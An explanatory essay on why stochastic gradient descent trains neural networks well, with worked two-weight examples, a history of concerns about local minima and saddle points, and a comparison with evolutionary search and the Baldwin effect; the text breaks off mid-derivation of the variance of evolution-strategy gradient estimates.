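# Why stochastic gradient descent works so well: its use of local information and the inductive bias that results, compared with evolutionary search

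## What stochastic gradient descent does and what information it uses

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the layered mathematical functions used in image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI systems. A network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, of which large language models have billions. Training means finding good values for these parameters. SGD starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them at once, each time in a direction that reduces the network's error on a few examples. It calculates each adjustment without estimating where the parameters will be a thousand steps later.

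Specialists in numerical optimization have usually advised against methods like gradient descent. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) repeats the standard complaints that it makes slow progress, is sensitive to the starting point and tends to get stuck, but also calls it the workhorse of neural network training. Why a method with these weaknesses works so well for neural networks is still partly an open problem. Evolutionary search is the natural method to compare it with, because it also improves a network by small changes but doesn't compute slopes.

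### The update rule

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers in the training data. For numerical outputs it is often the average squared error. Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the network's parameters, so we can picture it as a surface, called the loss landscape, whose height at each parameter setting is the loss. The gradient is the list of the surface's slopes at one point, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent steps the opposite way.

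Measuring the gradient on the whole data set before every step would be slow, so SGD uses a batch, a small random selection of training examples. With θ for the full list of parameters, one step is:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (average gradient over the batch, measured at θ(old))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus to compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. The batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, but equals it on average. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, connect this property to the classical method of the statisticians Robbins and Monro. Popular variants such as Adam adjust the step sizes during training, but still use gradients at the points they visit.

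### One step by hand

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, use it as their opening example. Given an input of 1, it outputs the product w₁·w₂. If the target is also 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and the two slopes are:

- for w₁: (w₁w₂ − 1) · w₂
- for w₂: (w₁w₂ − 1) · w₁

Both weights start at 0.5. The network outputs 0.25, so the error is −0.75 and the loss is about 0.281. Both slopes equal −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.0375 to 0.5375, which brings the output to 0.289 and the loss to 0.253. After ten steps both weights are about 0.85, and after twenty they are about 0.98 and the loss is below 0.001.

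Too large a learning rate can raise the loss. With η = 10, the same slopes would move both weights to 4.25, where the loss is about 146. Bandeira and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance travelled, and η is no larger than 1/L, then a step along the full gradient lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. For the step from (0.5, 0.5), this lower bound is 0.014, and the actual drop was 0.028.

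That guarantee is for the full gradient, and it is weaker for a batch. Suppose the target of 1 is the average of two noisy training examples, with targets 0.8 and 1.2. A batch of one then moves each weight from 0.5 to either 0.5275 or 0.5475, depending on which example is drawn. Both moves are in the right direction, and the resulting weights average to 0.5375, the value the full gradient gives. At (1, 1), however, where the full gradient is zero, a single example still moves each weight to 0.98 or 1.02. With a constant learning rate, SGD therefore ends up jittering near a minimum, so practitioners often shrink η as training goes on.

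### What goes into the step and what stays out

The step from (0.5, 0.5) used only two slopes, both measured at that point on a few examples. Researchers call this local information. The loss is zero everywhere on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, including at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), but the calculation used none of these points. If there had been a high ridge between the starting point and that curve, the first step would have been exactly the same.

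The slope for each parameter also depends on the current values of the others. At (0.5, 0.01) the slope for w₁ is about −0.01, fifty times flatter than the slope for w₂, because w₁ can hardly affect the output while w₂ is near zero. Once w₂ has grown, w₁ affects the output much more, but the gradient at (0.5, 0.01) contains no information about this later effect. At (0, 0), which is a saddle point, both slopes are zero and the weights never move, although the loss there is ½ and nearby points have lower loss. SGD is opportunistic in the sense that it makes whatever small change lowers the loss now, regardless of what follows.

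### Searching everywhere instead

Global search compares candidates from the whole space, which is easy with two weights. Trying 100 values of each takes 10,000 evaluations and is sure to land near the curve of solutions if the grid covers it. But each additional weight multiplies the number of evaluations by 100. Bandeira and colleagues use the same arithmetic to introduce the "curse of dimensionality": a grid with spacing 0.01 needs 100 points on an interval of length one and 10 billion in a five-dimensional cube. For a network with a million weights, the number of grid points would have about two million digits.

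The theoretical ideal of global search, described in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007), is a search over computer programs rather than weights. The complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A learner that considers every program consistent with the data, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, will in time predict any sequence that a computer can generate. This is hard to beat as a standard of good prediction, but it cannot be carried out, because no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general.

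Leonid Levin found the nearest workable version in the 1970s. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of n bits a 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. A program that needs t steps on its own therefore finishes after roughly 2ⁿ × t steps in total. The factor of 2ⁿ arises because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and nothing marks the right one in advance, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates that must share the time.

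*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives an example of how long this can take. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Its centre column looks random, yet a program of only 74.5 bits generates the first 500 entries. Testing all of the roughly 2.7 × 10²² candidates of that size would take about 850,000 years at a billion per second. Silva's engine did recover a program for Rule 30, but it combines search with rules that infer parts of a program's structure, and those rules prevent it from finding many programs.

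Silva also proves a lower bound for every method that learns about a candidate only through its score. The bound depends on how many of a program's open choices have to change together before the score changes at all. In one family of problems that Silva analyses, with 20 two-way choices, the best possible search needs 11 tries on average when the score reflects single corrections, and about 524,000 when the score stays flat until all 20 choices are right. The bound is a worst case, and it does not apply directly to SGD, because a gradient gives more information than a score. But a similar contrast holds for SGD. Small steps are efficient where partial progress changes the loss and useless where it does not, so the success of SGD is evidence about the networks and the tasks as much as about the method. Some researchers go further and think of deep learning as a form of program search made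 computationally feasible.

### One generation of evolutionary search

Evolutionary search varies candidates at random and keeps or weights them by a score, without needing gradients. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) traces one large family of these methods, evolution strategies (ES), to work by Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in the 1960s and 1970s. In the basic cycle it describes, the algorithm scores a batch of candidates, discards all but the best, and mutates the survivors slightly to produce the next batch.

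The two-weight network can serve again. Let the parent be (0.5, 0.5), with its loss of 0.281, and add small random numbers to it four times:

| Offspring | Random change | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10, −0.10 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.289 |
| B | −0.05, +0.15 | (0.45, 0.65) | 0.250 |
| C | −0.10, −0.05 | (0.40, 0.45) | 0.336 |
| D | +0.10, +0.05 | (0.60, 0.55) | 0.224 |

Selection keeps D, and the next generation consists of mutated copies of D. *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) distinguishes a scheme in which offspring always replace their parents from one in which parents compete with their offspring, so a good parent can survive when its offspring are worse. Here D beats the parent, so both schemes give the same result.

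Many modern evolution strategies use all the offspring rather than discarding the worst. They multiply each random change by how much better or worse than average its score was, and add up the results. For the four offspring above, the sums are +0.0086 for w₁ and +0.0107 for w₂. Both weights should therefore increase by nearly equal amounts, whereas following the gradient at the same point would increase them by exactly equal amounts. The four random trials give a rough estimate of the downhill direction without any calculus. This is unremarkable in a network with two weights, but how well the method works with millions of weights is one of the main points of dispute in comparisons of the two approaches.

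Evolution doesn't need slopes, so it can use scores that change abruptly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) explains that the method in effect optimizes the average score of candidates scattered around the current parameters, and that this average varies smoothly even where the score itself jumps. Evolution can therefore work with only the result at the end of a task, such as whether a player won the game or whether a robot arm picked up the object, two examples from *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter on evolving neural networks. The search is still local because the offspring lie close to the parent, and a distant solution has no more influence on the outcome than it has in SGD.

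### Inductive bias

A low loss on the training data does not determine what a network does with new inputs. Suppose the training data pair inputs 0, 1 and 2 with outputs 0, 1 and 2. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) fit perfectly, because the added term in g is zero at all three points. At x = 3, however, f gives 3 and g gives 9. Multiplying the added term by a suitable constant can produce any value at x = 3 without changing the fit to the data. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the strong general claim that infinitely many functions match any given data set, and that most of them are useless because they merely memorize it.

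The choice among solutions that fit the training data equally well therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its preference for some of those solutions over others. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). A learner needs such a bias to generalize at all, so the word doesn't imply a fault.

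*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia and colleagues, 2018) lists several possible sources of inductive bias, including the network's architecture, penalty terms in the loss and the optimization algorithm. Two small examples show when the algorithm matters. In the two-weight network, Lejay and colleagues show that w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training if the steps are very small. A run from (0.5, 0.5) therefore ends at (1, 1), while a run from (1.5, 0.1) ends near (1.62, 0.62). The weights differ, but their product is 1 in both cases, so the two trained networks compute the same function and make the same predictions.

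A model that predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂ can be trained on a single example in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. When a and b both start at 0, the loss has the same slope in both parameters at every step, so gradient descent raises them equally until each reaches ½. Given the new input (1, 0), the trained model predicts ½. The setting a = 1, b = 0 fits the training example just as well but predicts 1. No term in the loss favours the even split, which comes entirely from the starting point and the update rule. An evolutionary search from the same start would generally end at a different point on the line a + b = 1, depending on its random draws.

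### Two things to explain

The guarantee for small steps implies that the slopes must eventually approach zero, since the loss cannot fall forever, but it doesn't explain why local steps reach a low loss. Bandeira and colleagues point out that a small slope need not mean a nearly optimal loss. Their example is the function ε·log(1 + eˣ), whose slope never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and x = 100, the slope is about 0.01 and the value is about 1, even though the function gets arbitrarily close to 0 as x decreases. Real loss landscapes might have been full of such plateaus, or of pits with no way out. In practice, those of large networks mostly seem not to be, and explaining why requires looking at the landscape itself.

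A separate question is why the solutions SGD finds also work on new data. Large networks have enough parameters to fit their training examples in countless ways, most of which fail on other data, and Bandeira and colleagues count the reasons why such networks generalize among the central open questions of learning theory. Neither efficient training nor good generalization guarantees the other. A lookup table reaches zero training loss with almost no computation but gives no answer for an input outside the table. Enumerating short programs would generalize very well, because a short program can hardly reproduce unseen data by accident, but it would require too much computation to be feasible.

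## The fear of local minima and why it faded, 1951 to 2020

The statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the ancestor of SGD in 1951, in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They wanted to find the setting x at which the average response reaches a chosen target, when each trial gives only a noisy response. After every trial, their rule moves x by a small multiple of the gap between the target and the response. They proved that x converges to the right setting if the multiples shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that x can travel any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the effect of the noise dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions.

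Their proof also assumes, in essence, that the average response is below the target on one side of the right setting and above it on the other, so there is only one place where the rule can settle. A neural network's loss may have many such places, called local minima. Each is lower than everything nearby but higher than the lowest point elsewhere, and small downhill steps cannot leave it.

### Early objections to hill-climbing

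Early AI researchers discussed the same problem in terms of climbing to the highest score instead of descending to the lowest error. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote that the great virtue of hill-climbing is that the effort of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. He accepted that a climber could get trapped on a false peak, but thought that hard problems usually had a worse defect, which is that most small changes to a parameter leave the score unchanged and the rest change it a lot. The surface then consists mainly of flat regions, which Minsky called mesas, and a climber taking small steps wanders on them without gaining any information. Silva's puzzle with 20 choices that must all be right at once is an extreme case.

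The perceptron, an early neural network, adds up the weighted outputs of a fixed set of simple detectors and compares the total with a threshold. A theorem guaranteed that its learning rule would find correct weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, considered this guarantee empty, because a machine with finitely many settings could achieve the same by trying them all. They wanted to know how much faster learning was than blind search. They found that for some geometric tasks, learning time grows faster than exponentially with image size. They also described the many perceptron experiments of the 1960s as generally disappointing, because the machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and larger machines and longer runs seldom helped much.

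Minsky and Papert held that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", but they did not oppose learning machines. Liu (2023) points out in *Reading Perceptrons* that their book's analysis of learning adjusts only the output unit and keeps the hidden units, those between input and output, fixed. Their objection therefore concerned speed and prior structure, and left open what would happen if the hidden units learned too.

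### What happened when hidden units learned

Backpropagation made it practical to train hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, named local minima as the most obvious drawback of their method, but reported that in many tasks their networks very rarely got stuck in minima much worse than the best one. They had seen networks get stuck this way only when the networks had just enough connections for the task. They argued that a few more connections add dimensions to the space of weights, which provide paths around the barriers. The smooth response of their units, in place of the perceptron's abrupt threshold, also removed one source of Minsky's mesas.

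The networks were tiny. One had six inputs and two hidden units, and learned to detect mirror-symmetric patterns after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible inputs. Another learned 100 of 104 facts about an English and an Italian family tree, then got the remaining four right. Rumelhart and colleagues trained both by adding up the gradient over all the examples before each weight update, and used momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. Random batches therefore cannot explain why these networks avoided getting stuck in local minima.

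Other experimenters soon found problems on which backpropagation did get stuck, and found that the outcome could depend heavily on the starting weights. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the small networks of that period had a reputation for being finicky. This helped turn the field towards methods with convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global one. Researchers who trained larger networks later noticed that separate runs produced networks with different weights that performed about equally well.

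### How a saddle point differs from a trap

Gradient descent can stop only at a critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Whether it is trapped there depends on the curvature, meaning how the slope changes as one moves away in each direction. At a minimum the loss curves upward in every direction, but at a saddle point it curves downward in at least one, which gives gradient descent a way out.

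The two-weight network has a saddle at (0, 0), where its loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is ½. As t moves away from 0, the loss at first falls along the diagonal (t, t), where it equals ½(t² − 1)², and rises along the diagonal (t, −t), where it equals ½(t² + 1)². The curvatures at the saddle along these diagonals are −1 and +1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step near the saddle multiplies the displacement along the downhill diagonal by about 1.1 and along the uphill diagonal by about 0.9.

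A run that starts at (0.01, 0.01) therefore escapes, but slowly. After twenty steps the loss has fallen only from 0.4999 to 0.4955, and someone watching it might conclude that training had finished. The weights pass 0.5 at step 43 and reach 0.98 about twenty steps later. A run from (0.01, −0.01) goes straight into the saddle, because it has no displacement along the downhill diagonal. If the second weight starts at −0.0099 instead, the imbalance grows by a tenth at every step, and both weights pass 0.5 after about a hundred steps.

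Batch noise doesn't help at (0, 0) in this network, because the slopes for each example are zero there too. Random starting weights do help, and Rumelhart and colleagues already used small ones for this reason. Jason Lee, Max Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, proved more generally that if the starting point is random and the steps are small enough, full-batch gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a saddle with a strictly downward curvature. However, the theorem doesn't limit the time spent near saddles. Simon Du, Chi Jin and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed smooth functions with a series of saddles that delay plain gradient descent for a time exponential in the number of dimensions. Adding a little random noise to the parameters reduces this to polynomial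 time.

### Why bad minima should be rare in high dimensions

Whether saddles or bad minima are the usual obstacle depends on how many of each there are. Suppose, as a first approximation, that at a critical point the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. In two dimensions, a quarter of critical points would be minima. In 100 dimensions, about one in 10³⁰ would be.

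In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues based a more careful version of the argument on results from statistical physics. The physicists Bray and Dean had studied random Gaussian functions, which are random surfaces whose heights at any set of points follow a joint bell curve. At a critical point, the curvatures form a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the point's height. Many of the curvatures are negative at high points, but the semicircle shifts towards positive values as the height falls, until near the global minimum no negative curvatures remain. A critical point far above the global minimum is therefore almost certain to be a saddle, and almost all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. The exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of dimensions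 grows.

A trained network's loss isn't a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They looked for critical points with Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps and can converge to saddles as well as minima. The share of downward curvatures at these points rose with the loss, as predicted. The curvatures didn't follow the semicircle exactly, and many were close to zero, so flat ground surrounded the critical points. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that the real difficulty was saddles surrounded by plateaus, which can look like local minima during training. Gradient descent moves away from these saddles, but very slowly in directions where the curvature is slight, because its step in each direction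 is proportional to the curvature.

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the random surface from the network itself. They wrote the output of a network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by all the weights along it, provided that the units on it are switched on. With several further assumptions, the loss takes the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. They assumed that:

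- every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network one pixel feeds many paths
- every path is switched on with the same probability, regardless of the input
- the network has many redundant weights, and the distinct ones are spread almost evenly over its connections
- the squares of the weights add up to a fixed total

Mathematicians had already worked out the critical points of this spin glass. For very large systems, the only critical points in the lowest energy band are local minima. The next band also contains saddles with one downward direction, the one above that adds saddles with two, and so on. Above a certain energy, nearly every critical point is a saddle with many downward directions. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD descends into the low bands and stops there. Reaching the global minimum from there would take exponentially long, but they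 argued that doing so would be pointless because the global minimum often overfits the training data.

They trained 1,000 networks with SGD at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The final test losses varied widely among the small networks and much less among the large ones, even after rescaling to make the sizes comparable. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. Finding a slightly lower minimum therefore helps less on new data in a large network than in a small one.

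The experiment is better evidence than the derivation. Choromanska and colleagues called some of their own assumptions possibly unrealistic, and Baskerville, Keating and colleagues called them "very strong" in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), which extended the analysis to other types of unit. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has given up deriving explicit links to spin glasses and instead uses functions like them as a convenient testing ground for gradient descent. The theory also only counts critical points, and many runs could still end in a rare minimum if it lay at the bottom of a wide valley. And a minimum close to the global one is only useful if the global one is low, which a random surface doesn't guarantee.

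As Dauphin and colleagues note, Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that networks with a single linear hidden layer have saddle points but no local minima above the global one. This result doesn't depend on randomness. The two-weight network is the smallest example. Its only critical points are the saddle at (0, 0) and the curve of perfect solutions.

### How extra units help

Networks with nonlinear units do have traps, and a small change to the two-weight network creates one. If the hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise, the network outputs w₂ · max(w₁, 0) for an input of 1. When w₁ is negative, the output and both slopes are zero, so the loss stays at ½. When w₁ starts positive but w₂ is negative and larger in size, gradient descent pushes w₁ below zero before w₂ can turn positive. With small random weights drawn from a bell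 curve centred on zero, and very small steps, five starts in eight end in this trap.

If the network instead adds up the outputs of ten such units, one unit with a good start is enough, because its contribution keeps growing until the total reaches 1. The trap still exists, but training fails only if all ten units start badly, which has a probability of (5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.9%.

Proofs of convergence for very wide networks rely on a different advantage of size. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples and y the list of targets. With squared error and very small steps, the errors change according to the equation:

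d(u − y)/dt = −K(u − y)

Each entry of the matrix K measures, for a pair of examples, how much a step that corrects the output for one also changes the output for the other. If K stayed constant and its smallest eigenvalue were a positive number λ, every error would shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), and training would reach zero loss regardless of bumps in the loss landscape. In the original two-weight network, K is the single number w₁² + w₂², and training stalls at the saddle because K is zero there.

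Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that K does stay constant in the limit of infinite width. We can see why in a linear network with m hidden units, each with two weights of typical size 1, whose summed output is divided by √m. K is then the average of w₁² + w₂² over the units, which is close to 2 when m is large. To correct an error of 1, each weight only has to change by about 1/(2√m) times the other weight in its unit. With 10,000 units, that factor is half a percent, so K hardly changes while the output reaches the target.

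In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Simon Du, Xiyu Zhai and colleagues proved a version for finite networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If no two inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough, full-batch gradient descent from random weights drives the training loss to zero at an exponential rate. The width they required grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10¹⁸ units, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than any real network has.

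The wide-network theorems also leave out the learning of new features, which is what made backpropagation interesting. They prove that gradient descent can reach zero loss when no hidden unit changes much, so the network in effect reweights a fixed set of random features. This brings it closer to the perceptron that Minsky and Papert criticized. In the family-tree network of 1986, by contrast, one hidden unit learned to distinguish English from Italian people, another to encode a person's generation, and a third to encode the branch of the family. None of these features was explicit in the inputs, and learning them let the network fill in facts it had never seen.

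### Low-loss paths between solutions

More direct evidence about real landscapes came from finding paths of low loss between separately trained networks. Such paths can exist even though the straight line between the two networks' weights usually crosses a region of high loss, as if a ridge separated two valleys. Timur Garipov, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, replaced the straight line with a curve that had a single bend, and trained the position of the bend to keep the loss low along the whole curve. For modern image networks, both the training loss and the test error stayed nearly as low along the curve as at its ends. Felix Draxler, Kambis Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, got the same result with a method that chemists use to find the lowest-energy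 path between two states of a molecule.

The linear toy network shows how extra units can open such a path. With two weights, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect solutions, but any path between them must pass through w₁ = 0, where the output is zero and the loss is ½. Adding a second hidden unit, with both weights at zero, makes it possible to avoid this barrier. The first unit's contribution to the output can fall gradually from 1 to 0 while the second's rises from 0 to 1, which keeps the total at 1. The first unit's weights, now at (0, 0), can then move to (−1, −1) while the second unit's contribution falls back to 0. The loss stays at zero throughout. Rumelhart and colleagues had this kind of detour in mind in 1986.

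Both groups had to search for their paths, which SGD doesn't normally follow, and they only connected solutions that training had already found. Their results make it unlikely that those solutions are isolated minima, but they don't rule out bad minima elsewhere.

### Traps that remain

Bad minima exist, and in some simple problems training often finds them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir, 2018) studies a case about as favourable as one could design. The targets come from a network that sums the outputs of k ReLUs, whose weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The network being trained has the same form and the same number of units, so a perfect solution exists. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is an average over that whole distribution, so a shortage of data can't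 cause training to fail.

Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that this problem has local minima above the global one for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, gradient descent from random starts ended in such minima quite often, and more often as k grew. Larger networks therefore don't always have fewer bad minima, but here k sets the size of the task as well as the size of the network. When the trained network had slightly more units than the target network, bad minima became much rarer. Their frequency seems to depend on how much larger the network is than the task requires, as Rumelhart and colleagues had observed with their spare connections.

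A minimum can also have zero training error and still generalize poorly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Shengchao Liu, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Dimitris Achlioptas (2020) trained standard image networks on images with random labels, then restored the correct labels and continued training from the resulting weights. Plain SGD fitted the correct labels too, but these networks did much worse on test images than networks trained from ordinary random weights.

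The model a·x₁ + b·x₂ with its single training example shows how this can happen. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ended at (½, ½), but from (5, −5) it ends at (5.5, −4.5). The model again fits the training example perfectly, but it now predicts 5.5 instead of ½ for the input (1, 0). The gradient contains no information about the difference between a and b, so that difference stays the same throughout training.

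Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, would gradually remove the difference. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas found the same in real networks, where a bad starting point did no lasting harm if they trained with standard regularization, such as weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. They took this as evidence that regularization contributes more to good generalization, and SGD less, than researchers had assumed. But they deliberately chose a bad starting point, whereas ordinary training starts from small random weights. The experiment shows that SGD doesn't find good solutions from every starting point, though it may still tend to find them from the usual ones.

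### Fitting random labels

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues had already shown in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a network can reach low training loss without generalizing. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label, which left no relation between images and labels to learn, and trained standard networks using SGD with the usual settings. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored only about 10% on test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on the random labels took longer than training on the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

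The explanations of easy training in this section are consistent with that result, since the convergence proof for wide networks holds for any labels and the spin-glass argument replaces the data with random noise. For the same reason, they cannot explain why a network does well on new images. When trained on the true labels, the same Inception network also reached 100% training accuracy, and it classified about 86% of the test images correctly even without weight decay or data augmentation. With both, it classified about 89% correctly.

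## Evolutionary search against gradients, 1987 to 2025

Random labels still give gradient descent a slope to follow, because each image that a network gets right lowers the loss. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, studied a problem with no slope. They imagined an organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections, and so 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million. The network helps the organism reproduce only if every connection is right. As in Silva's puzzle with 20 choices, a nearly correct setting gives no advantage, so evolution can find the right one only by chance.

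### How learning can supply a slope

Hinton and Nowlan let their organisms learn. Each connection has a gene with three possible forms. Form 1 makes the connection, form 0 leaves it out, and form ? leaves it to be set by learning. An organism tries random settings of its ? connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it finds the correct network. Its offspring inherit its genes but nothing that it learned.

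Turney's *How to Shift Bias* gives the details. The population has 1,000 organisms, and each gene starts as ? with probability ½ and as 0 or 1 with probability ¼ each. If the correct network has all 20 connections, an organism that finds it after i guesses has a fitness of 1 + 19(1,000 − i)/1,000. Fitness ranges from 1 for an organism that never finds the correct network to 20 for one born with it. Fitter organisms mate more often.

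An organism with even one 0 gene cannot succeed, and only about 3 of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0s. An organism with no 0s and thirteen question marks has about an 11% chance of finding the correct network in its lifetime. The chance is 62% with ten question marks and nearly 100% with seven. Replacing a question mark with a 1 doubles the chance that each guess is correct, so partial progress now raises fitness.

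After 50 generations the 0 genes had disappeared, leaving about 55% 1s and 45% question marks. Selection put little pressure on organisms to replace the last few question marks, because an organism with five of them needs about 32 guesses, which gives it a fitness of 19.4 out of 20. James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution even though organisms don't inherit what their parents learned, and biologists call this idea the Baldwin effect.

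The simulation produced 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible settings. But those organisms could make up to 50 million guesses between them, so learning didn't reduce the total number of trials. Hinton and Nowlan point out that their argument depends on a guess taking far fewer resources than producing a new organism. They also accept that a single spike of fitness is an extreme case, and that the effect matters little if the fitness landscape already has good slopes.

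Their claim that evolution without learning never solved the problem has held up less well. They thought that even if a correct organism appeared, mating would break up its genes before they spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, calculated that a correct parent passes on the whole correct genotype in about one mating out of 19. With a fitness of 20, it mates about 20 times, so it leaves slightly more than one correct offspring on average, and the genotype spreads. In their simulations without learning, the correct genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

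Those runs started with half of all genes correct, against a quarter in the original. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reports that evolution without learning has a fair chance only if the starting share of correct genes is not too low, for example above 0.4. The 14% is about what chance would produce, since 150,000 random settings have a 13% chance of including the correct one. Evolution without learning can keep the correct setting once it has found it, but it can do no better than guess until then.

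### Evolving a starting point for gradient descent

The same idea works when networks learn by gradient descent. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and breeds from the best. They trained every network briefly and selected those that did best afterwards. The next generation inherited their weights from before this training, with random noise added, so selection favoured good starting points for learning.

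One task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at it than the first generation, and their loss had risen at times. But gradient descent could train them in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that started from ordinary random weights. The ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals before they separated birds from fish, while the evolved ones learned all these distinctions together.

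With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, evolution used 40 million passes to find a starting point that saved about 1,450. It could reduce the total number of passes only if the starting point helped with many later tasks, which Midler and Vazquez didn't test. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps before further training, no better than untrained ones. SGD alone and the genetic algorithm alone both reached the maximum of 1,000 steps.

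The journal eLife published two critical reviews alongside *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. One reviewer asked for a comparison in which networks go through repeated brief training and added noise without selection, because it is unclear how much selection contributed. The other pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms already inherited only their starting state, and that other researchers had published nearly the same algorithm in 2020. This reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on the amount of training per generation. The study did measure faster learning, but it doesn't establish that selection caused it.

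### How much more a gradient tells than a score

Where a slope exists, SGD and evolution need very different amounts of computation to learn about it. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all n parameters with about twice the computation needed to produce the network's output. In a fully connected layer, computing the output takes one multiplication per weight. The backward pass takes two more, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the slope for that weight. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) accordingly estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation.

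Without backpropagation, one could estimate the gradient by changing each parameter slightly in turn and recording how the loss changes. With n parameters, this takes n + 1 evaluations of the loss, or about a billion for a network with a billion parameters. Backpropagation takes only as much computation as three evaluations. Evolution strategies (ES) need far fewer than n + 1 evaluations because they change all the parameters at once, but they give only a rough estimate of the gradient.

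We can calculate how rough the gradient estimate from evolution strategies (ES) is when the loss has a constant slope. ES draws N random perturbations, each a list of n independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. These perturbations are equally likely to point in any direction, so we can rotate the axes until the gradient points along the first one. We also set the gradient's length to 1, so the change in loss from each perturbation equals its first entry. ES multiplies each perturbation by that change and averages the results.

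- The first entry of this average is a mean of N squared random numbers. Its average value is 1, and its average square is 1 + 2/N.
- Each of the other n − 1 entries is a mean of N products of independent random numbers. Its average value is 0, and its average square is 1/N.

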